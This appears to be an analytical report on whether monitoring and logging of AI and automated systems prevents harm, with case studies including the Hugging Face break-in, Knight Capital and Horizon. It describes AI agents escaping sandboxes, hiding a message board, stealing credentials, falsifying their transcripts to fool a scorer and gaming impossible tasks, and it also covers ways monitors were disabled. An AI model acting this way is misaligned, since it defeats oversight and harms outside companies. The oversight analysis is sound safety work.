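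OpenAI restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but it shows only that no harm was observed in a small group of users over a short period. The replay also has limits, because the model, as OpenAI notes, doesn't always repeat the same behaviour, and the company had designed the safeguards with these particular incidents in mind.

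The pause is the strongest part of the case, because it stopped the model from doing anything further while it lasted. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who thinks it a good sign that the company withdrew a popular system even though this slowed its own progress. But thezvi is less reassured. He accepts that watching a model in use can reveal an underlying problem, but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to escape and get better at it. He thinks a developer who patches each incident without fixing the cause will face a larger failure later.

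OpenAI both patched the problem and tried to fix a cause, by training the model to remember instructions. The account doesn't separate the effects of these changes. If the restored model behaves better, the improvement could come from the training, the monitor, or users who can now see what is happening.

When the new monitor pauses a session, the user can examine the work and decide whether to let the model continue. Users know what they asked for, so they are well placed to spot a false alarm. But they also want the task finished, and after many false alarms they would get used to approving without checking. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

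### Monitoring at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents could start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored the models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

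METR found that the AI companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. To test this, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, played the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or deceived the existing monitors with modest effort.

METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, whereas a model has to do its difficult thinking in a chain of thought that a monitor can read. If Anthropic's monitors had read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attacks almost immediately. This argument is reasonable for the models of early 2026 but weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which appears to need written reasoning less than its predecessor did.

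The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that they included escapes from isolated environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agents had done. METR collected the incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. They show that such behaviour occurs across the industry, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. A company that monitors more carefully would also contribute more incidents to a list like this.

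METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. METR assessed the risk from what agents might be able to do, so its report doesn't measure how much harm the companies' monitoring has prevented.

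### Google DeepMind's measures

Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring its own agents comes closest to measuring the right things. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a roadmap that treats an AI agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee who could misuse their access. The company intends to measure its monitoring's coverage, detection rate (recall) and response time.

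These correspond closely to the first three factors in the earlier model of harm averted. They leave out the fourth, how much of the harm a response removes, and the rate of false alarms. Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because the company would have to know about the misbehaviour it failed to catch. The roadmap suggests a partial solution in practice drills, where staff know in advance what the monitors should find.

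As the models it uses get better at avoiding detection, DeepMind would go beyond reading their chain of thought and study their behaviour and possibly their internal workings. As the models become capable of greater harm, the company would move from delayed review to blocking actions before they happen. Delayed review remains acceptable for low-risk actions that people can reverse.

A prototype monitor has analysed a million completed coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to achieve the user's goal, not from hostile intent. Clearer instructions might prevent many such events. The finding is less reassuring about hostile agents, since an agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would be less likely to be flagged. An overeager agent can also do as much damage as a hostile one. DeepMind used what it learned from the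 prototype to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so that staff can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) lists the three kinds of threat that Google DeepMind's roadmap covers: loss of control, such as a hidden, unmonitored deployment; sabotage of work, such as quietly worsening safety research; and direct harm, such as stealing a model or destroying important assets. An organisation that used this list to monitor loan decisions would be watching for the wrong things, because a search for rogue behaviour would find nothing wrong with the lender's software.

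Few organisations could afford the same arrangements anyway. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that businesses don't have the monitoring systems that regulators assume exist. In their example, a bank uses agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be too expensive to be practical, and some of the records would belong to other companies that don't share them. Checking outputs as they appear adds further cost, and one such system at Anthropic could make a model more than 20% more expensive to run.

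The need for monitoring is growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. People still have to review the alerts. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and 71% of analysts report burnout.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The companies above mostly chose their own monitoring arrangements, but lawmakers have begun to require some. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risks from using them internally. The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed rules on records for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants.

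The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. Four articles contain the main duties on logs and monitoring.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
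| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it may present a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use |

Article 12 states the purposes of the logs but mostly doesn't specify their contents. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

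Together, the articles cover more of the steps between keeping a record and preventing harm than a duty to keep logs would. Article 26 matters most for interruption because it requires deployers to monitor the system and stop using it when they have reason to think it presents a risk, but it can't make them recognise the risk. The invented lender could record every application, appoint two reviewers, follow the provider's instructions and still see nothing wrong in refusing someone with zero months in her job.

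The articles also don't protect everyone. The lender's scoring rule might not count as AI under the Act if people wrote it entirely by hand. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor by following existing EU rules on their internal governance. Writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles would not generally require AI companies to monitor their internal coding agents. The six-month minimum could be too short for an applicant who discovers a year later that the same lender refused many people like her.

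The duties for high-risk systems have not produced results yet because they do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

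### A public database of moderation decisions

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has imposed a record-keeping duty since 2023. When an online platform removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. Platforms other than small businesses must also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each statement includes the type of restriction, the reason for it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

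Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, studied 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. They compared the records with the platforms' transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The platforms also differed substantially in how they moderated content and filled in the database.

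This is evidence about the quality of the records. Researchers could use the database to find contradictions, which is a benefit of making logs public, but not to find out how many decisions were wrong, because it doesn't include the posts. For example, if a record says a platform removed a video for hate speech, researchers can't tell from it whether the video was a threat or a history lesson.

The database also records only restrictions, so it omits harmful posts that a platform left alone. A platform could submit half as many records by making fewer mistakes or by ignoring more abuse. The law separately requires platforms to report how many users complained about decisions and how many decisions the platforms reversed. Reversals come closer to measuring harm, although many people never complain and a platform may reject a valid complaint.

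### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

Unlike the moderation database, the audit measures something close to harm. It compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a large disparity, keep using the tool and still comply with it. A disparity also doesn't prove that the tool treated anyone unfairly, since the groups may differ in relevant experience.

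In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers a good deal of discretion to decide whether their software counts. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted no audit has no tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

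A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggested that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was also missing violations of the law. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

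Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people. Most of the test calls that auditors made to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department. The difference between one case and 17 measures compliance with the duty to audit and publish. It does not show how many candidates lost a job unfairly, or whether any employer changed its software after an audit.

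### Comparing systems with and without monitoring

To estimate how much harm monitoring prevents, researchers would need to compare systems that differ only in whether anyone monitors them. Neither the companies' monitoring nor the records required by law have provided such a comparison.

Between the incidents and the restored access, OpenAI changed the model's training, its tests, its monitor and what users could see. The models also changed from month to month. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore couldn't separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of improvements in the models and their new abilities to do damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents monitoring as one safeguard alongside training, isolated environments and measures that block actions.

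The effects of the legal duties are hard to measure because there is little to compare them with. The Digital Services Act and Local Law 144 each applied to a whole class of organisations from a set date, and records of how those organisations behaved earlier mostly don't exist. Small platforms don't have to use the moderation database, but they differ from Facebook or TikTok in too many ways to be a good comparison group. The AI Act's two starting dates don't provide a good comparison either, because one applies to loans and hiring and the other to medical devices.

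Counting harm by the monitor's own alerts would bias a study even if it had a good comparison group. Suppose two identical departments each use an agent that causes ten harmful incidents a month. The monitored department finds eight of its incidents, while the other hears about two through complaints. By these counts, the monitored department looks four times as dangerous. Researchers would need a measure of harm that works equally well in both departments, as Olken had when his engineers dug into the roads.

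A company could run a fair test without leaving dangerous systems unwatched. It could keep the same blocks on serious actions everywhere and randomly assign ordinary tasks to live monitoring or to a review the next day. Examiners who didn't know which tasks were in which group could check a random sample of the finished work for damage. Similarly, the lender could randomly choose half of its branches for daily checks of refused applications, and later telephone a sample of refused applicants from every branch to find out how many refusals were wrong.

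## Case reports: harm that was recorded as it happened

Case reports are useful for their detail. An investigator who has the logs, emails and staff accounts can often tell which step failed between the first record of a problem and when somebody stopped the harm. But each report describes a single organisation at a time when things went badly wrong, so case reports don't supply the missing comparison.

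### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent orders by mistake. Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The software, called a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

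In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and no procedure required a second person to check. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and they never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on, so a new kind of customer order would restart it on the eighth server with nothing to stop it.

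At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and described an error. It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Over about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. At the opening, senior staff saw on a monitoring tool that a large position was growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The tool did not display the limit, send alerts or block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

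Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

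Nobody examined the emails. Senior people looked at the position monitor and could see that something was wrong, but the firm had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC says that Knight could have prevented the losses if its monitoring had included the emails. This is plausible, since 89 minutes is long enough to check eight servers. But the order doesn't give the number of similar emails that arrived on ordinary mornings. If there were hundreds, ignoring them was reasonable until 1 August. The case for preventive controls is stronger. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and a program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

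Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had warnings weeks before AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of tests of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a dated account of what its staff and monitoring tools detected.

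The agents had access to an internal store of software packages. During training in the spring, agents discovered that they could leave each other messages there, and later that they could use the store to reach the internet. Staff saw parts of this on several occasions.

| Date | What staff saw | What they decided | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not lead to an effective response | About six weeks |
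| 27 June | An alert about unusual activity on the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | An alert after the package store failed, and signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days |

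Each signal was accurate, and on 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the store as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of either the board's existence or its significance. They treated the problem as a software flaw, fixed it and reported it to the supplier. Rebuilding the store also erased the messages. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

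Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), accepting that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response and that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident.

It is less certain that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. An internal research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. A model that had learned to do this might have done it again in the next test. The late May sighting was probably more valuable, because training runs were still under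 way and OpenAI could have changed what the model was learning.

### The break-in and the response

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code.

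OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the intruding agents' activity on its systems. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining intruding agents and contacted another company whose service they had been using as a base. Some of them then found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one told the others on the message board.

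In this documented case, monitoring limited harm, but it is hard to measure how much. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process stopped them. Hugging Face's response therefore prevented only what the remaining agents would have done next, which may have been much less than the attack's earlier pace suggests. The response also came about two days after the break-in began, too late to keep the stolen data private.

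SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded agent actions and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or data. When SecureWorld published the article, that finding was based on Hugging Face's own investigation.

Hugging Face had some advantages over OpenAI. Nobody was supposed to be attacking its servers, while OpenAI's responders were looking at a test that asked agents to attack software. Hugging Face could also cancel its own credentials as soon as it understood the problem.

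Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own network. Staff investigated and began stopping the tests at 17:37.

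Agents gained much of their access to OpenAI's internal systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop. At 14:43 they stole further credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. There is no sign that the agents used these to switch the tool off, but an intruder who did so could prevent later alerts.

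OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. Both companies had records of the attack, and comparing them made each company's records more useful.

### Would the new monitor have prevented it?

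OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay described earlier supports this, although part of the improvement comes from covering tests that the older monitors left out.

The monitor would probably have raised an alert. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some described their own actions as unauthorised or out of scope. OpenAI also tested its monitors on records of real misbehaviour, which avoids one weakness of experiments in which researchers tell a model to misbehave.

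But, as in the replay, OpenAI knew what to look for. It says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection rate for the types of behaviour in this incident. It made these improvements for its review of past records, and it's unclear how much they improved the monitor in daily use. A fair test would use an incident that the monitor's developers had never seen.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. The rate matters particularly for ExploitGym, where the task is to attack software, so an agent doing its job can look suspicious. Suppose OpenAI tests 30,000 agents, none of which leaves its environment, and the monitor wrongly pages staff about 1% of them. Staff would receive 300 pages and, at 30 minutes each, spend 150 hours investigating them.

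A warning of "more than a day" could also have come after the first escape. Agents first reached the internet three days before they extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so a page sent one day before the extraction would have come two days after they first got out.

The larger difficulty with the claim is that OpenAI had already received alerts 14 days and six days before the break-in. If staff had treated the new alert like the one of 19 July, they would probably have stopped the tests within six hours and prevented the break-in, but the agents would have carried on if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

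The new page might have been more persuasive, because it could have included reasoning in which an agent discussed attacking another company. OpenAI also now instructs responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These are reasons to expect a better response, but the replay tested only the monitor. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, so their investigation doesn't confirm the claim either.

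OpenAI's other experiments suggest that preventing the behaviour might have helped more. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that it gives its customers' models, and agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems in some cases fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left these safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities.

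### Agents that falsified their records

A monitor that reads transcripts depends on their accuracy. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that an agent had falsified part of its own record, so that the transcript showed a command or result different from the real one. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they can't rule out having missed subtler ones. In Ghosh's much smaller experiment, a model given the chance to alter its transcript never did.

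OpenAI's technical report also describes tampering, but says that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that reach its monitors and automated graders. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's monitors may get a different copy of the record from the one the outside researchers received, or OpenAI may be describing attempts during training, since the surrounding passage is about training, while Wijk and colleagues studied the July tests.

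Neither document explains the difference, and the researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs. OpenAI's assurance is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Someone could check it by comparing the 96 transcripts with what the monitors would have received for the same runs.

Agents had to take visible steps to set up the technique, and they made little effort to disguise their chain of thought. A monitor that read everything could have detected an agent preparing to falsify its record, even if it couldn't tell what the agent did afterward.

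The agents' reasons for tampering complicate the argument that monitoring deters harm. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the answers to their tests without solving them. They had also read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answers. At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, always to deceive this scorer rather than a person.

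Wijk and colleagues found that the same effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so an agent could have submitted its improvised answer and passed.

In Ghosh's experiment, telling a model about a reviewer reduced cheating. In this incident, agents that expected a check on their method worked hard to defeat it. Among other differences from the experiment, many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, some agents could work for days, and they could recruit others to help. The incident shows that an organisation can't assume a watched agent will comply, though it doesn't show that expecting a review usually makes agents behave worse.

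### Rereading the old records

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of earlier training and test runs. The first known file that agents wrote to the package store dated from 20 April, almost three months before the attack. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents had become more likely to probe systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

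The records also pointed to impossible tasks as a cause, because agents given them had looked for other ways to pass. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI can use this finding to remove impossible tasks or to train models to stop when they meet one.

Much of this evidence was available before July. OpenAI's researchers reread it because of the attack on Hugging Face, and they knew from the attack what to search for. Before the attack, they would have had to find the same pattern among millions of runs without knowing that agents might use a software store to talk to each other.

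Reading on this scale is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, mainly to have AI agents analyse the transcripts and messages. That averages roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, though many were extremely long.

The researchers also had reason to doubt GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have detected one. They say they could not have investigated so much material in the time they had without its help.

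### Horizon: a record that courts trusted

Unlike staff at Knight and OpenAI, who were slow to act on records that were mostly right, the British Post Office acted firmly on records that were often wrong. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed managers whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference and in many cases prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

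The law made those figures difficult to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts again presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster who blamed the software therefore needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it.

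Fujitsu kept a separate log of known errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, including faults that affected branch accounts. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in the software had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch records without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 sub-postmasters in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by law in 2024. By then some of those convicted had died and others had waited more than 20 years.

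The Post Office's conduct was also a cause. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal strongly criticised it for failing to investigate sub-postmasters' complaints about Horizon and failing to disclose the system's problems. The presumption made the missing disclosure far more damaging. A court that knew about the problems could still have rejected Horizon's figures, but a defendant who couldn't get evidence of a fault had little else to dispute them with.

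Horizon therefore caused harm through a record that people treated as proof. More detailed logging would have helped only if sub-postmasters and their lawyers could see it. The same kind of harm could happen on a smaller scale at the invented lender. If a refused applicant complained, an employee might check the log, see that it recorded zero months in her job, and tell her the refusal was correct.

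### Why prevented harms rarely become cases

Published cases make monitoring look less effective than it is. The public knows about Knight's emails because the firm lost $460 million and a regulator investigated. If someone had read the first email and repaired the eighth server by 8:30, the loss and the investigation would not have happened, and the emails would probably never have become public.

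Suppose monitoring gives a group of organisations 100 accurate warnings of serious harm, and staff prevent the harm in 90 cases. If eight of the ten failures become public but only two of the successes do, a reader will find two successes among ten cases and might conclude that monitoring works 20% of the time, when the real figure is 90%.

Organisations have reasons not to publicise their successes in stopping harm. They would have to admit that their software had tried to do something harmful, they might help an attacker by describing how they caught it, and they would find it hard to prove what would have happened otherwise. Hugging Face's defence became public partly because it did not stop the agents before they had taken data, so there was an attack to disclose. The report of OpenAI's quick response to a model's escape in September, described earlier, is of a rarer kind because the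 response came before any known harm to outsiders.

Hindsight adds another bias, because an investigator who works backwards from a disaster will often find a warning that somebody ignored. To judge whether the advice of 27 June was careless, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had closed without any harm following. OpenAI's report doesn't give that number, and the SEC's order also omits how many routine emails Knight's staff received.

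Some failures are missing too, because nobody detects them or because organisations may keep quiet about them. Outside investigators can also feel pressure over what they publish. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text notes it.

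These biases prevent anyone from calculating a success rate from the published cases, but two of the cases are enough to refute a claim that recording and monitoring a system makes it safe. Knight and OpenAI each had an accurate warning before the harm began, and serious harm followed anyway.

Case reports of harm leave out the problems that people caught in time, but aviation investigators have many examples of these. In the US, pilots and other aviation workers can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Because reporting is voluntary, investigators can't tell from these reports how often such problems occur.

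## How organisations separate monitoring from productivity tooling

People in an organisation can use the same log of automated decisions for different purposes. At the lender in the earlier example, the finance team could use it to calculate the cost of each application, an engineer to find out why the software was slow, and a manager to rank loan officers by speed. Reviewers use the same log to look for wrong refusals. If the lender says it monitors every decision, it could mean any of these uses, but only the reviewers are looking for harm.

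Transcripts of AI coding agents are also used for different purposes. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate from transcripts how much time coding agents save. On a small sample of 34, its estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, to learn how people use it. OpenAI's internal monitor checks the same kind of transcript for misbehaviour. A program that estimates working hours well may be useless for finding sabotage, because nobody has designed it to find sabotage or tested whether it can.

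Usage data can show where monitoring is needed. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Longer stretches give a person fewer chances to notice a mistake. Anthropic concluded that effective oversight will require new ways of monitoring agents after release.

### Six tests

The table lists six questions that help distinguish a search for harm from productivity tooling. Several reflect official requirements, such as FedRAMP's rule that reviewers report findings to named people and the EU AI Act's duty to suspend a system that may present a risk.

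| Test | A search for harm | Productivity tooling |
|---|---|---|
| What question does the tool answer? | Which decisions hurt someone or broke a rule? | How much work gets done, how fast and at what cost? |
| Who receives the result? | Someone whose job is to act on harm | Managers, the finance team or engineers |
| Is the recipient independent of the team the tool measures? | Yes, at least for serious findings | Often not, and it rarely matters |
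| Are the records complete and protected from alteration? | They cover every relevant decision in enough detail to judge it, and any change is detectable | A sample or a daily total is usually enough |
| How long does the organisation keep them? | At least as long as a harm may take to come to light | As long as they help to fix faults or compare periods |
| Can a bad result stop the system? | Yes, a named person or a program can pause it | It usually leads to a new target or a change of supplier |

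The most important factors are what a tool measures and the power to stop the system. The lender could keep a complete, tamper-proof archive of decision times for ten years and send it to an independent auditor, but the auditor would learn nothing from it about wrong refusals. Two reviewers reading a small sample of refusals would be looking for harm, even if they missed most of it.

Monitoring should be independent of the team whose work it checks, because the team that redesigned the lender's form has a reason to blame the falling approval rate on a bad week. Independence also matters when managers reward a team for its figures, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law), whether it counts alerts or loans.

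These tests identify what a tool is for, not how well it works.

### Audit records and engineering logs

The test of completeness and protection raises a technical question about what a record must contain to count as evidence. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that many businesses answer it badly by labelling an ordinary log as an audit record.

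Tallam, who works at the company Kamiwaza, proposes a design with five "planes" for controlling AI agents in businesses. The "reasoning plane" decides whether each action an agent proposes may go ahead. The other four carry out that decision through the business's network, identity system, devices and data stores.

In Tallam's account, an engineering log helps a developer find a fault. The programmer chooses what to write in it, often as free text, and nothing guarantees that it is complete, consistent or unaltered. An audit record is for someone who has to establish what happened and who authorised it, possibly long afterwards. It differs from an engineering log in four ways:

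- Every record has the same fixed structure, so a program can search and compare them.
- The system produces one record for every decision, whether or not a programmer remembered to ask for it.
- A digital signature on each record reveals changes, and a mathematical link between records reveals deletions.
- An investigator who has only some of the records can still work out limits on what the agent did.

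Suppose the lender's agent emails an applicant's employer. An engineering log might show that the email went out and took 0.4 seconds. Tallam's record would identify the loan officer who delegated the application, the agent that passed on the employment check and the second agent that sent the email. It would also include the rules that allowed the email, whether each of the four planes performed its function, and references to related records.

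Suppose the record of the agent's next step is missing. The links in the surrounding records would reveal the gap, and the record of delegated authority might show that the agent could read bank statements but not make payments. An investigator could then rule out a payment without knowing what the agent did. In an ordinary log, a missing record would look the same as the agent having done nothing.

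Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 synthetic workflows and reports that it never left out an action that had taken place. The evidence for a second property is less clear, because Tallam defines it as requiring the range of possible actions to narrow as an investigator finds more records, but describes the test as confirming that the range never shrinks. Tallam leaves testing the full system on working agents to future research.

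The claim of completeness depends on every action passing through the reasoning plane. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet through a store of software packages used a route the company hadn't intended. A design like Tallam's would record the use of such a route only if it also controlled that route.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, add that a record can include every action and still not show whether an agent broke a rule. Their example is a log that shows an agent querying a database but leaves out the query and the data it returned. They prove that if a rule depends on information that no relevant record contains, nobody can tell from the records whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the system logs.

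Suppose the lender adopts a rule that its software must not refuse anyone for leaving the employment question blank. The lender's log stores a blank as zero, so an auditor can't distinguish applicants who skipped the question from those who started work last week. The lender would need to record the original answer as well as the number the software used.

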